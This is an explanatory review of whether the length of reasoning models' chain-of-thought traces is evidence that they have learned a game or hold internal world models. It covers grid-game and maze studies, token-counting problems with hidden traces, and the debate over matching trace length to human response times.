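# Chain-of-thought length as evidence about learning and internal world models in reasoning models

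## Reasoning traces, their length, and what they could be evidence of

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write intermediate text before it answers or acts. This text is called the model's trace, or chain of thought. Language models read and write text in units called tokens, which are often words or parts of words. OpenAI says its models may generate anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem.

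Some researchers treat this variation as evidence about what a model has learned. Suppose a reasoning model plays an unfamiliar video game without instructions, and writes long traces for its first moves and short ones later. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar et al., 2026) reports this pattern in actual play. Has the model learned how the game works?

*Twin* (2026), a paper about a system for playing unknown games, opens with a human player who presses a button, watches what changes, and within a handful of tries has a working mental model of the controls, the objects and what counts as winning, which is enough to plan a few moves ahead. A player with such a model stops puzzling over each press, so it would be reasonable to take shorter deliberation as evidence of learning. The inference is weaker for a reasoning model, partly because of how training produces traces and partly because many other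 things shorten them.

### How training produces long traces

A language model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that this is a limitation because many problems require a chain of steps, where each step depends on the previous result and the number of steps depends on the problem. A single pass has no general way to run a chain as long as the problem requires. The model can get around this by writing out a partial result, which becomes part of its input, and continuing from there. In an idealised analysis they cite, a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) that may write *t* tokens can simulate any *t*-step computation.

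This result is the best theoretical reason to expect length to carry information, because a problem with more steps should need more written tokens. But it only shows what those tokens make possible. It doesn't show that a given token contributed to the computation, or that a model stops writing once the computation is done.

The training itself constrains length only loosely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, sets out the procedure for a model called R1-Zero. For each question the model writes 16 outputs, and a rule-based checker compares each final answer with the known one. An output's reward $r_i$ becomes an "advantage", which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

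$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Training then makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. (The real reward also depends on whether the reasoning and the answer are in the required format.) The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right output gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. An output that reached the right answer in 500 tokens gets the same advantage as one that took 5,000. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the central difficulty of the method as having to supervise a very large number of tokens with one final reward.

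R1-Zero's traces still grew, while its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Presumably the longer outputs were right more often because they contained more checking and more alternative approaches. DeepSeek also contributed to the growth by doubling the maximum output length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after about 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, at which point both length and performance jumped. Length and accuracy don't always rise together, however. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports that responses got shorter early in reinforcement learning even though accuracy improved, and that rewarding length directly made responses much longer but hardly changed accuracy.

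Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, conclude that researchers should not read length as a measure of difficulty or effort, since training typically puts no direct pressure on the intermediate tokens. The warning is sound, but training does put indirect pressure on them, because it favours extra checks that make a right answer more likely. A reward based only on the answer puts no pressure on the model to shorten its traces. Consistent with this, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, found that each problem has a range of lengths at which DeepSeek-R1 does best, and that accuracy falls beyond it. Many long traces return to formulations of the problem that the model has already considered, which they call rumination. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) offers a guess that people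 equate length with difficulty because vendors charge by the output token.

### Counting the trace

Trace length usually means the number of tokens. Botos and colleagues counted characters, and other studies count steps, meaning sentences or stages of a solution (in games, a step is also a move). These measures mostly rise and fall together for one model writing in one language. They may not do so across models, because each family of models has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so the same paragraph yields different token counts.

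Converting token counts from one tokenizer to another is difficult when the text is hidden. *Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares OpenAI's o1-mini with other models by counting tokens with the tokenizer of Qwen2.5, an open model. For o1-mini, OpenAI disclosed only a visible summary and the numbers of hidden and visible tokens. The paper therefore estimates the length of the hidden reasoning by multiplying the ratio of hidden to visible tokens by the length of the summary in Qwen2.5 tokens. With 3,000 hidden tokens, 500 visible ones and a summary of 550 Qwen2.5 tokens (numbers made up for illustration), the estimate would be 3,300. This method assumes that the ratio between the two tokenizers' counts is the same for the hidden reasoning as for the summary, which nobody outside OpenAI can check.

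Large commercial vendors now normally hide reasoning traces. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users a summary but bill for the whole trace, according to *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), and *CoIn* (2025) points out that customers cannot verify the token count. The length of a summary is a poor guide to the length of the trace. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), the visible thoughts of a Gemini model averaged 251 words, or roughly 359 tokens, while Google's reported count was 4.7 times as high. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the visible text levelled off near 350 tokens however large a budget the researchers allowed, while the reported count grew steadily. Measuring only the visible text would therefore have wrongly suggested that the model had stopped responding to the budget.

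The token counts that OpenAI reports may not be exact. In *Discrepancy in Token Counts*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user asked o4-mini to say hello world and another asked for a poem about token costs. Both got a count of exactly 192 reasoning tokens (3 × 64), and an example in *Predictive Auditing* shows 2,624 (41 × 64). These counts look rounded, although OpenAI's guide calls the reported number exact, and some later counts, such as 11 and 13 for GPT-5.6, are clearly unrounded. Rounding to multiples of 64 would matter little for a mathematics problem, but it could erase most of the variation among the short traces of routine play. The total output count is a worse substitute. In *Gpt-5.6*, a forum thread from July 2026, a user reported a response with 21,064 reasoning tokens and a four-character chess move, but a stated total of 466,818 output tokens. OpenAI staff escalated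 the complaint without confirming a fault.

The reasoning effort setting tells a model how much to reason before answering. *Reasoning*, a documentation page for the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute, shows how much this setting differs between models. By default, Claude Opus 5.5 runs at medium effort, Claude Fable 5.1 at high and Kimi K3.1 Pro at max. DeepSeek's V4-Pro currently treats a request for low effort as one for high. For GPT-5.6 the setting is only a ceiling, so the model may use no reasoning tokens on a prompt that looks easy, even at high effort. In *AI4Fire* (2026), a test of language models on wildfire tasks that left every model at its default, the median reasoning token counts were zero for Claude models, 0 to 55 for GPT-6 Astra and 197 to 1,158 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A reported zero in that test does not establish that reasoning was off. *Inference for Reasoning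 Models* (2026) recommends recording reasoning and answer tokens separately, and warns against assuming that a model obeys a budget written into its prompt. A trace that reached the output cap is unfinished and should be recorded separately from short traces.

Most of these problems become less serious when a researcher can read the full trace, keeps the settings fixed, and compares a model only with itself. The question about games at least involves this kind of comparison.

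### What the model might have learned

A world model is an internal representation of how a domain works that a model can use to predict, plan or answer new questions about the domain. Researchers use the term for at least three different achievements, and a game with keys and doors shows how much they differ.

In the least demanding sense, a model has a world model if it can predict the next event, such as a key vanishing from the board when the player walks onto it. A large enough memory of past boards could produce the same prediction.

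A second achievement is an internal state that researchers can read. They might find a pattern in the model's hidden activity (the numbers its layers compute as it processes text) that tracks where the key is and whether the player holds it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) explains that even when an internal representation stands for something, a set of active concepts falls short of a claim about the world. If "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it may be representing the instruction to kill humans or the instruction not to. Similarly, activity that encodes "key" and "door" does not amount to the rule that keys open doors. A readable representation may also be inert, meaning that the model never uses it for the task.

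When people say a player understands a game, they usually mean that the player has learned structure it can use for new tasks. Such a player can cope with a rearranged level, say what would happen if the door were missing, or pursue a different goal under the same rules. Being able to state rules does not guarantee this kind of understanding. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) examines one model's play in which the model planned its route with a rule that contradicted some of the measurements it had printed.

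"Learned" is also ambiguous. A model can learn in its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts and that persist between conversations, or it can learn in context, where its input changes its behaviour but not its weights. Chalmers draws a related distinction between standing beliefs, which a neural network would hold in its weights, and active judgements, which would show up in its activations. When Botos and colleagues had reasoning models play games, all the learning was in context. The weights never changed, and at each move the model received the history of the game, which in the main condition included its own earlier reasoning. A conventional game-learning program in the same study went through 100,000 weight updates per level.

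Reasoning traces should start short in a fresh session if the model learned the game in its weights, but long again if it learned in context, because the transcript it learned from is gone. A model that learns in context may not keep a lasting representation of the game from move to move, since it can rebuild what it needs from the transcript each time.

### Other reasons for a trace to shorten

A learned world model would explain why reasoning traces get shorter, because once the model has learned the rules, it has less to work out. But at least five other explanations predict the same decline.

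The model may write less because it is copying a winning plan from earlier in the transcript. In *Bridging the Reasoning Gap* (2025), researchers put a handwritten strategy into o1-mini's prompt for planning problems, and the model used over 4,000 fewer reasoning tokens per task. Model-generated strategies saved around 2,000. A strategy in the prompt gives the model some knowledge, but the model did not have to discover it, and in a game it may be a memorised route with no general rule behind it. Models can also copy the length of earlier traces. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) found that worked examples in the prompt drew many traces towards about 100 tokens, apparently because models imitate what they are shown, so a few short traces in a transcript could lead to more short ones. Whether a model can copy its earlier reasoning depends partly on vendor defaults. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models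 receive their available earlier reasoning back by default, but its previous models do not.

A reasoning trace may also get shorter because the problem has become easier or more familiar. Crossing an empty corridor takes less reasoning than dealing with a strange object, whatever the model has learned in between. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 on common and rare versions of the same tasks. The model used far more tokens to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, though its accuracy was 99.9% in one case and 100% in the other. A simple cipher gave a similar result, while three other kinds of task showed almost no difference. The findings partly support the optimistic reading of trace length, because length varied with familiarity even when accuracy was too close to perfect to do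 so. But o1 learned nothing between the long traces and the short ones, which counts against that reading.

A longer context can shorten reasoning traces by itself. For games, this is the most troublesome alternative explanation for shorter traces, because the transcript grows with every move. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested models on the same problems with and without unrelated material in the context. On a set of hard science questions, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 12,927 reasoning tokens per question in isolation and 3,334 when an unrelated problem came earlier in the conversation. This was a 74% drop, but accuracy barely changed. On olympiad mathematics, adding a long extract from Shakespeare's plays shortened Qwen3.5-27B's traces by 43%, and accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. Kimi K2 Thinking, however, wrote slightly more on the mathematics problems when another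 problem came first.

The shortened traces mostly lose self-checking. In Qwen3-32B, the Shakespeare prefix shortened the stretch before the first candidate answer by 12.4% and the stretch after it by 36.1%. Rodionov and colleagues then took nearly finished traces, removed the last 64 tokens and let the model continue. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time with nothing else in the prompt, and 46% of the time with 16,000 irrelevant tokens in front. This effect is not learning, because the added tokens were irrelevant. However, if context length alone determined trace length, traces would shorten fairly steadily and would not lengthen again at the start of a new level.

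Short traces can also come from giving up, meaning that the model stops proposing and testing hypotheses and outputs a move anyway. Rodionov and colleagues review earlier work that found models tend to write too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones. Whether the model goes on to win distinguishes giving up from most other causes of short traces, so a length curve is nearly useless without the score.

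Finally, some of the reasoning may have moved from the written trace into the model's hidden activity, in which case a shorter trace may accompany as much reasoning as before. Tokens differ in how much computation goes into choosing them. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) proposes measuring effort by the share of tokens for which the model's prediction keeps changing until the deeper layers. A shift into hidden activity would be equally compatible with a learned world model and a well-practiced shortcut.

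### How far the pattern should shift a belief

Several of these explanations can hold at once, so asking which one is true is often the wrong question. It is more useful to ask how much more often traces shorten when a model has learned the game than when it has not. That quantity is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule says what to do with it:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{shortening} \mid \text{learned})}{P(\text{shortening} \mid \text{not learned})}$$

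Shorter traces can be weak evidence of learning even if they nearly always accompany it. The percentages here are invented for illustration. If traces shorten in 90% of cases where a model has learned the game, and in 60% of cases where it hasn't because copying, growing context and other factors also shorten them, then shortening is 1.5 times as likely when the model has learned. Someone who sees traces shorten should then raise their probability that the model has learned the game from 50% to 60%, or from 10% to about 14%, depending on where they started.

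On the same numbers, a failure to shorten would be more informative. It happens in 10% of cases with learning and 40% of cases without, a likelihood ratio of 0.25, which lowers a 50% probability of learning to 20%. Ten runs of one model on one game provide less evidence than ten independent factors of 1.5 would, because whatever shortened the traces in the first run, such as a growing transcript, probably also affects the other nine.

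To make shortening stronger evidence of learning, a researcher has to lower the 60% by designing the experiment to rule out other explanations. One way is to give the model an equally long transcript with no useful information about the game, and count only the shortening beyond what that transcript produces. If this extra shortening appeared in 80% of cases with learning and 20% of cases without, the likelihood ratio would be 4, and a 50% prior probability of learning would rise to 80%.

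## Trace length while a model learns an unfamiliar game

The pattern of long early traces and short later ones comes from *Reason to Play*, in which Botos and colleagues gave eight reasoning models small grid games to play without telling them the rules. They compared the models with 32 people who had learned the same games inside a brain scanner for an earlier study. Five of the models are from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, and the other three are DeepSeek's V3.2, V4-Flash and V4-Pro. The researchers could read whole traces instead of summaries because these models' reasoning isn't hidden.

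### The games and the players

In a game called BAIT, the player has to collect a key and reach a door without stepping into a hole, and can fill a hole by pushing a box into it. Players have to work all of this out themselves. People saw coloured squares with abstract symbols on them, and the models received text that listed objects by colour and position, so nothing identified the key as a key. Each game has nine levels, and later levels introduce new objects or effects. Late in BAIT, for example, the player has to forge the key by pushing metal into a mould. The paper reports twelve games, six for each of two groups of participants, but five titles appear in both groups, so only seven are distinct.

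A model had to win a level twice in a row before it could advance. Human players had 60 seconds on each level, restarting whenever they won or died, and then moved on whether or not they had won. Botos and colleagues later applied the two-win rule to the human records and ignored all levels after the first one that a person failed to win twice in a row.

The best models found their first wins about as quickly as people did. The study measures discovery as the total number of steps up to the first win on a level, including failed attempts. Averaged over the games, the median was 73 steps for people, 71 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 65 for V4-Pro. DDQN, a conventional game-learning program, needed 4,657.

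Solve rates are harder to compare. V3.2 won 87% of levels and people won 76%. But the human figure matches the share of all levels that people won under their original schedule, including levels they reached without mastering the previous one. V3.2's figure apparently covers only the levels it had qualified to play, since the paper elsewhere puts its solve rate at 65%.

The study also tested EMPA, a program that builds an explicit theory of a game's rules and plans with it. Even though its designers supplied the basic vocabulary of the game-writing language and a simulator, EMPA won only 54% of levels on average, and 6% on BAIT. An agent with an explicit world model can therefore still play badly, so a poor score doesn't prove that a player has failed to learn the rules.

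### What the traces contained

The evidence on trace length comes from a single run, in which DeepSeek V3.2 played BAIT for 210 steps. A figure plots the number of characters the model wrote at each step. Length jumps at the start of each episode (one attempt at a level) and when the player meets a new interaction, and it falls while the model carries out a plan it has already made. The jumps are smaller on later levels, which Botos and colleagues take as a sign that the model is building a theory of the game that transfers from level to level.

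The researchers distinguish eight modes of reasoning and illustrate each with an excerpt from a different V3.2 run, on a game called ZELDA. This game also has a key and a door, but it adds wandering enemies. The prompt gave only the available actions and the answer format.

The model's first trace ran to 12,115 characters, perhaps 3,000 tokens. Most of it dealt with working out which object on the board was the player, which the paper calls self-identification. A person with a keyboard can do this in a second. Next came hypothesis generation, in which the model went through the candidates and worked out which squares it could reach if it were the green object or the dark blue one. It then chose to move up. The dark blue object moved from (6,9) to (6,8), and the model concluded that dark blue was the player, an example of causal verification. It went on to spatial planning, found that green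 was 8 squares away and orange 15, and decided to visit green first.

By steps 17 to 21, the traces had shrunk to a few short sentences, saying for example that the player was at (12,4) and orange was at (17,4), so the next move was to the right. The paper calls the change to this terse style mode switching. After the first win, at step 33, the model wrote that stepping onto green while carrying orange had probably completed the level (theory consolidation). At step 71, it died when it touched a gold object. In its next trace, the model weighed the name "gold", which suggested treasure, against the death and guessed that gold was an enemy (conflict resolution).

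The remaining mode, theory simplification, comes from step 34, the start of the second attempt. According to the paper, the model applied Occam's razor and cut its plan down to the essentials. The model wrote that it already knew a good path, from its starting square to orange and then to green, and it dropped its earlier idea of visiting green first. But it had just won this level, so the path could be a remembered route as easily as a theory. Its explanation at step 33 is closer to a theory, because it would still hold if the objects were somewhere else.

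These excerpts support the optimistic reading better than a length curve could, because the model hypothesizes in the long trace and executes in the short ones. But the case study reports only the first trace's length and doesn't count how often the model does each. The evidence linking hypothesizing and executing to trace length therefore comes from only a few steps.

### Replayed paths

The number of steps a player takes to win a level again is further evidence of what it learned from the first win. People needed a median of 32 steps for each later win on a level. The models needed 45 to 88, or roughly 1.4 to 2.8 times as many, even though most of them had found their first wins about as fast as people. Botos and colleagues call this a discovery–execution gap. They attribute part of the gap to models repeating their first winning path, including its detours, while people keep only the steps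 that matter.

In the ZELDA run, the first win took about 33 moves. Going straight from the start to orange and then to green would take 27, if no walls are in the way. A player that knows the rule can skip the extra six or so moves, while one that copies its earlier path will repeat them.

Step counts also help to tell whether short traces come from copying or understanding. If traces get shorter but the winning path doesn't, the model is probably copying. If both get shorter, the model has at least worked out which steps it can leave out.

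Replay doesn't show that a model has failed to understand the game, though. The prompt in the ZELDA run did not ask for short routes, and leaving a known safe path can get the player killed. People also had a reason to hurry, since they played against a 60-second clock for a bonus that depended on their winning scores. Moves alone are also ambiguous. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026), people thought aloud while playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. The paper points out that someone who keeps pushing an object may be experimenting, carrying out a solution or persisting in a mistake.

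### Does the length curve show a transferable theory?

The most obvious weakness is that the published curve shows one run of one model on one game. V3.2 also had the highest average solve rate of the eight models, so its runs are the most likely to show signs of learning. The run is also only 210 steps long. V3.2 typically needed 44 steps for its first win on a BAIT level and then had to win again before advancing, so the run probably covers only a few levels. The claim that jumps get smaller on later levels may therefore rest on two or three comparisons. Botos and colleagues have released a viewer that replays every session and plots the length of its reasoning, so it should be easy to count how many runs show the same decline.

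Measuring in characters instead of tokens matters much less, because the curve compares one model only with itself.

Jumps in trace length at the start of an episode are weak evidence of learning or novelty, because the model also has to plan the whole route from the starting square. Even a model that knew every rule would have more to work out there than halfway down a corridor. Jumps after a new interaction look more informative, since a new interaction can happen at any point in an episode. However, some of these jumps may also occur at the start of an episode. When the player dies on touching an unknown object, the episode ends, and in the next trace the model has to both make sense of the surprise and plan a new route.

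The smaller jumps on later levels are the best evidence for Botos and colleagues' interpretation. A new level has a new layout, so a memorised route is of little use, and later levels tend to add rules, which should make traces longer. But as they acknowledge, some levels are easier than the ones before them. A large drop after the first level may also have a simpler explanation. In the ZELDA run, the model spent most of its very long first trace working out which object was the player. Colours keep their meaning within a game, so a model has to solve that problem only once. If the BAIT run began the same way, much of the later reduction in trace length could come from remembering this one fact, which transfers between levels but is much less than a theory of the game.

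The published curve also doesn't control for the growing transcript, which could itself shorten traces. Rodionov and colleagues shortened the traces of Qwen3.5-27B, one of the eight players, by adding irrelevant text.

### Earlier reasoning as notes

The players in the main condition could reread everything they had written. This alone could explain much of the decline, because a model that has written down what orange does can look it up instead of working it out again.

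Botos and colleagues also ran an action-only condition, in which the conversation contained past observations and moves but no reasoning. The solve rate of V3.2 fell from 65% to 18%, and that of the largest Qwen model from 55% to 19%. The paper describes the drop as uniform across models, but its figures contradict this. Solve rates ranged from 11% to 65% with copied reasoning and from 13% to 31% without it, so the model that scored 11% with copied reasoning must have scored at least 13% without it.

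Written reasoning clearly helps the strong players win. They may need to reason about the current move, or they may need their notes from earlier moves. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it has no condition that removes the old traces while still letting the model reason before each move.

Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, on tasks where a model uses software tools over several turns. They deleted the reasoning from all earlier turns, kept the actions and results, and let the model reason as usual in the current turn. Across eight models, the change in success rate ranged from a gain of 3.9 percentage points to a loss of 51.3. Size didn't explain the difference, since models with 32 billion parameters spanned almost the whole range. Evidently only some models depend on their old traces. None of the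 game-playing models was among the eight, so we can't tell where V3.2 would fall.

If old traces serve as notes, a model might write less when it can see them, but the evidence is mixed. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), Chen, Lin and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-Flash in four kinds of conversation. Keeping its earlier reasoning in view reduced the average number of reasoning tokens per decision in social role-play and emotional support, but increased it in charity fundraising and price haggling. Changing the format had a more consistent effect. With earlier reasoning in view in both formats, the model used 35% to 62% fewer reasoning tokens per decision when the same conversations were recast as a series of tool calls than in ordinary conversation.

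So rereading might explain the decline in the BAIT run, but this can't be assumed. Chen and colleagues also measured how many four-word phrases in a trace had already appeared in the model's earlier reasoning. The same count on the game traces would show how much the short ones repeat old notes.

### Why the brain scans don't bear on traces

Botos and colleagues also report that the models' hidden activity predicts human players' brain activity about ten times better than conventional game-learning programs do. In visual areas, the correlation between predicted and measured signals reached 0.07 to 0.10 for the strongest models, compared with less than 0.015 for the best conventional program. Together with the length curve, this result might suggest that the traces follow a humanlike course of learning, but it does not establish that they do.

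The result can't show what long or short traces mean, because no trace existed when the researchers measured each model's activity. They gave the model a record of a person's play, with none of the model's own reasoning in it. They recorded its activity at the last token of that input, before it had written anything, and reset the context between time steps.

The match with brain activity is also weak evidence about learning from the game. Cutting the history to a tenth of its length reduced the accuracy of the predictions only modestly, and adding advice about the game to the prompt made little difference. Botos and colleagues conclude that the match reflects how the models represent the current state of the game rather than learning or planning. V3.2, whose traces supply the evidence on length, predicted brain activity less well than the Qwen models did.

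### A maze study with the opposite pattern

*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (November 2026), a maze study, found that traces were shortest when something had gone wrong. The models were shown each maze as a picture from above. They were given the goal and the six actions, such as turning, stepping forward and toggling, but not what any object did. At each turn they received the current picture, up to three earlier ones and a short summary of past events.

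Claude Opus 4.8, which could decide how much to think, wrote a median of 234 thinking tokens after a move that changed nothing (1,301 turns) and 579 after a move that made progress (299 turns). If trace length tracked surprise, failed moves should have led to more thinking, as new interactions did in the BAIT run. The study concludes that Claude reasons least just after events contradict its picture of the maze.

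This comparison avoids two of the problems with the game study. Each query was a separate conversation, so Claude had no earlier reasoning to reread and no growing chat history that could have shortened its traces.

But Claude's failed episodes confound this comparison too. Claude failed 46 of the 50 mazes, and it walked into a wall in 91% of the last 30 actions of those episodes. That makes about 1,250 collisions (46 × 30 × 0.91), nearly as many as all the turns in the group with short traces, so most of that group probably comes from episodes in which Claude was already stuck in a loop. It may have thought hard about the first collision and very little about the twentieth, and a median over all of them would hide this.

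Claude may also have failed to notice that its moves had no effect, and a failed move can surprise a model only if the model notices the failure. Claude received no written statement of what its last move had changed, so it had to compare two pictures. In preliminary tests on other mazes, three models together solved 27 of 45 episodes when they also had a written description of the current state, and 5 of 45 without it, which suggests that relying on pictures made the task much harder. The grid games gave positions as text, which made failed moves much easier to spot.

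Despite both objections, short traces are not good evidence of learning. Claude's short traces mostly came when its play had stopped working, and someone who saw only their lengths could have mistaken them for the routine moves of a player who knew the maze.

Long traces were not reliable evidence of learning either. Kimi K2.6 produced a median of 20,184 output tokens per query and Qwen 3.6-27B produced 16,444, compared with 289 for Claude. Both explored more of the mazes than Claude, but each solved one and Claude solved four.

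All three models had trouble with switches, the one mechanism whose working they couldn't guess. A switch opens a distant gate if the player flips it while standing on it. The models stood on a working switch in 38 of the 105 episodes with a switch, but flipped one only twice. They opened 15 doors with keys, which takes similar effort but follows a familiar convention.

Two newer models played much better. GPT-6 Astra solved 11 mazes and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 7. Astra walked into walls on 7% of its forward moves and Opus 5.5 on 2%, compared with 82% for Opus 4.8. Both also used fewer output tokens per new square reached than the earlier models. The study doesn't compare their thinking after failed and successful moves, so the contrast between 234 and 579 tokens may be specific to the older model. Neither newer model solved any of the 35 mazes with a switch. Astra tried to pick the switch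 up 63 times but never toggled it while standing on it, so it did not discover the rule.

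## Trace length compared with human response times

Nobody knew in advance how much thought a move in those games and mazes required, so there was no outside standard for judging whether a trace was long or short. Psychologists use response time as a measure of difficulty for people, since a problem that most people answer slowly probably takes more work than one they answer quickly. If a reasoning model also writes more on the problems that people answer slowly, its trace length reflects something about the problems and not just the model's habits.

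Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues looked for this match in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, published in PNAS in November 2025. They gave people and DeepSeek-R1 the same problems, timed the people and counted the model's reasoning tokens. The model's response time would have been a poor measure because it depends more on the hardware than on the problem, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains.

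An early version of the study covered four kinds of reasoning, and the published version covers seven tasks. Two are arithmetic, with the sums written in digits or in words. The others are syllogisms, judgements about whether statements are consistent, relational reasoning (if A is left of B and B is left of C, where is A?), intuitive judgements about short stories, and ARC puzzles. In an ARC puzzle, the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid.

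### Two correlations

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that human response times and token counts had an average correlation of 0.57 within tasks and 0.97 across tasks. The within-task correlation measures whether problems of the same type, such as syllogisms, drew longer traces when they took people longer. A correlation of 0.57 means that token counts account for about a third of the variation in response times.

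The across-task correlation is higher but rests on only seven points, because the researchers average response time and token count over all the problems in each task. Chance is still an unlikely explanation. If the seven tasks were a random sample of reasoning tasks, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.80 to nearly 1. But the researchers chose the tasks, two of the seven are arithmetic, and the range from short sums to coloured grids is very wide. Almost any quantity that is small for sums and large for grids, such as the length of the question, would correlate well with response time across these tasks.

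ARC puzzles took both people and models the longest, so they help to produce the high figure. Within ARC, however, trace length poorly predicts which puzzles take people longer. Han-yu Wang's *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) reanalysed the released data and found rank correlations of only 0.16 to 0.30 for five reasoning models. When Hu and Wang left ARC out and tested two other models on the remaining six tasks, the across-task correlation was 0.89, but with six points the same kind of confidence interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.99.

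### The exchange of letters

PNAS published three critical letters in 2026, and de Varda and colleagues replied to each.

*Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues, 2026) objects that a correlation between trace length and human response times doesn't show that the tokens help the model reach the answer. If they did, longer traces should raise accuracy and shorter ones should lower it. Vankov and colleagues varied the reasoning effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on six of the tasks, and in one condition removed the trace. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six. On a dozen sums from the original study, people took longer when the numbers had two digits, but the model wrote about as many tokens as it did for single digits. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models reproduce a pattern in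 their training examples, where harder problems came with longer solutions. They also cite experiments on mazes, where researchers can calculate the difficulty.

De Varda and colleagues replied that traces are linked to accuracy and that their length increases with several dimensions of a problem's complexity. Hu and Wang cite this reply and attribute the long traces that models write even for 2 + 2 to a floor effect, in which length grows with complexity but hardly varies among trivial problems.

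Testing whether a model stays accurate without its trace doesn't settle whether trace length indicates difficulty. A person who mutters over a hard sum shows that it is hard, whether or not the muttering helps. But if a model still answers most problems correctly without its trace, it didn't need those tokens, so their number can't measure how much computation the problem required.

Yueqing Hu's letter is about faithfulness, or how well a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. A trace may be what Hu calls performative scaffolding, text that influences the tokens after it without representing what the model is computing. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace need not be faithful for its length to match the effort of human thinking, and that people's spoken accounts of their own reasoning aren't transparent either. De Varda had already told MIT News that traces often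 contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is correct, and that the real computation probably isn't in language. The reply seems right about length, but it makes the match harder to explain by the content of the traces.

In a letter, Marin Dujmović uses an analogy between a bird and a car to argue that two systems can behave alike but work differently. For instance, both take longer to cover a longer distance, but they move by different mechanisms. De Varda and colleagues accept that their result doesn't show a shared mechanism. They argue that it is still worth explaining at what they call the rational level, which concerns what a problem demands of any solver with limited resources, whatever steps the solver takes. That position is reasonable, but narrower than the claim that reasoning models think like people.

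### Does the match depend on effort?

In May 2026, Hu and Wang tested whether the match between trace length and human response times changes when a model reasons more or less. (Yueqing Hu also wrote the letter about faithfulness.) They ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B on the six tasks at low, medium and high effort. The across-task correlation was 0.89 at every setting, and the average within-task correlation stayed at about 0.51.

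Trace length hardly changed with the effort setting either. On arithmetic, both models wrote about as many tokens at high effort as at low effort. The differences between effort levels were larger on tasks with longer traces, but still small compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang warn in their methods section that if effort fails to change trace length, a stable match is uninformative. By that standard, much of their main result is uninformative. They conclude that the setting only limits how long a trace can be, and that training has already fixed how the model divides its tokens among problems. They may be right, but raising the limit is a weak test of this idea because the models rarely reach it.

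The study correlates the logarithms of token counts and response times, so a setting that doubled every trace would have added the same constant to the logarithm of each token count and left the correlations unchanged. A setting could have changed the correlations only if it lengthened some traces by a larger factor than others.

The statistical tests are inconclusive too. For the hypothesis that effort changes the match, Hu and Wang obtained Bayes factors of 0.41 to 0.43, which means that the data were about 2.4 times as likely if effort makes no difference. By convention, a Bayes factor must be below one third to count as moderate evidence of no effect. Each test used only 12 pairs of correlations, from two models and six tasks.

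The near-constant lengths also weaken the objection from accuracy. If the effort settings changed trace length as little when Vankov and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy would be expected to change little between low and high effort, and only the condition with no trace was a real test. Some of the tasks also left little room for improvement. Han-yu Wang excluded arithmetic from his reanalysis because every reasoning model was at ceiling on it.

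Higher reasoning effort can improve a model's accuracy on harder problems. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, ran GPT-OSS-20B on 160 problems at low and high effort. On the 52 problems that people found hardest, the model got 28 right at low effort and 36 at high effort. On the easiest third, high effort gave no significant advantage.

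### Sums with and without a carry

Hu and Wang's evidence from arithmetic is more persuasive. They compared addition with subtraction, sums without a carry with sums that need one, sums of two numbers with sums of three, and one-digit numbers with two-digit numbers. They made each comparison with problems written in digits and again with problems written in words. People took longer on the harder version in all eight comparisons, and the two models wrote more on it in 47 of 48 cases (eight comparisons, two models, three effort settings).

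The three settings produced nearly the same token counts, so the 48 cases are closer to 16 comparisons made three times, and counting them all overstates the evidence. The tally also leaves out the size of each difference. A model that writes 2% more tokens on two-digit sums than on one-digit sums counts as a success, even if people take twice as long on the two-digit sums. The tally is therefore compatible with Vankov and colleagues' finding that the two kinds of sum drew similar numbers of tokens.

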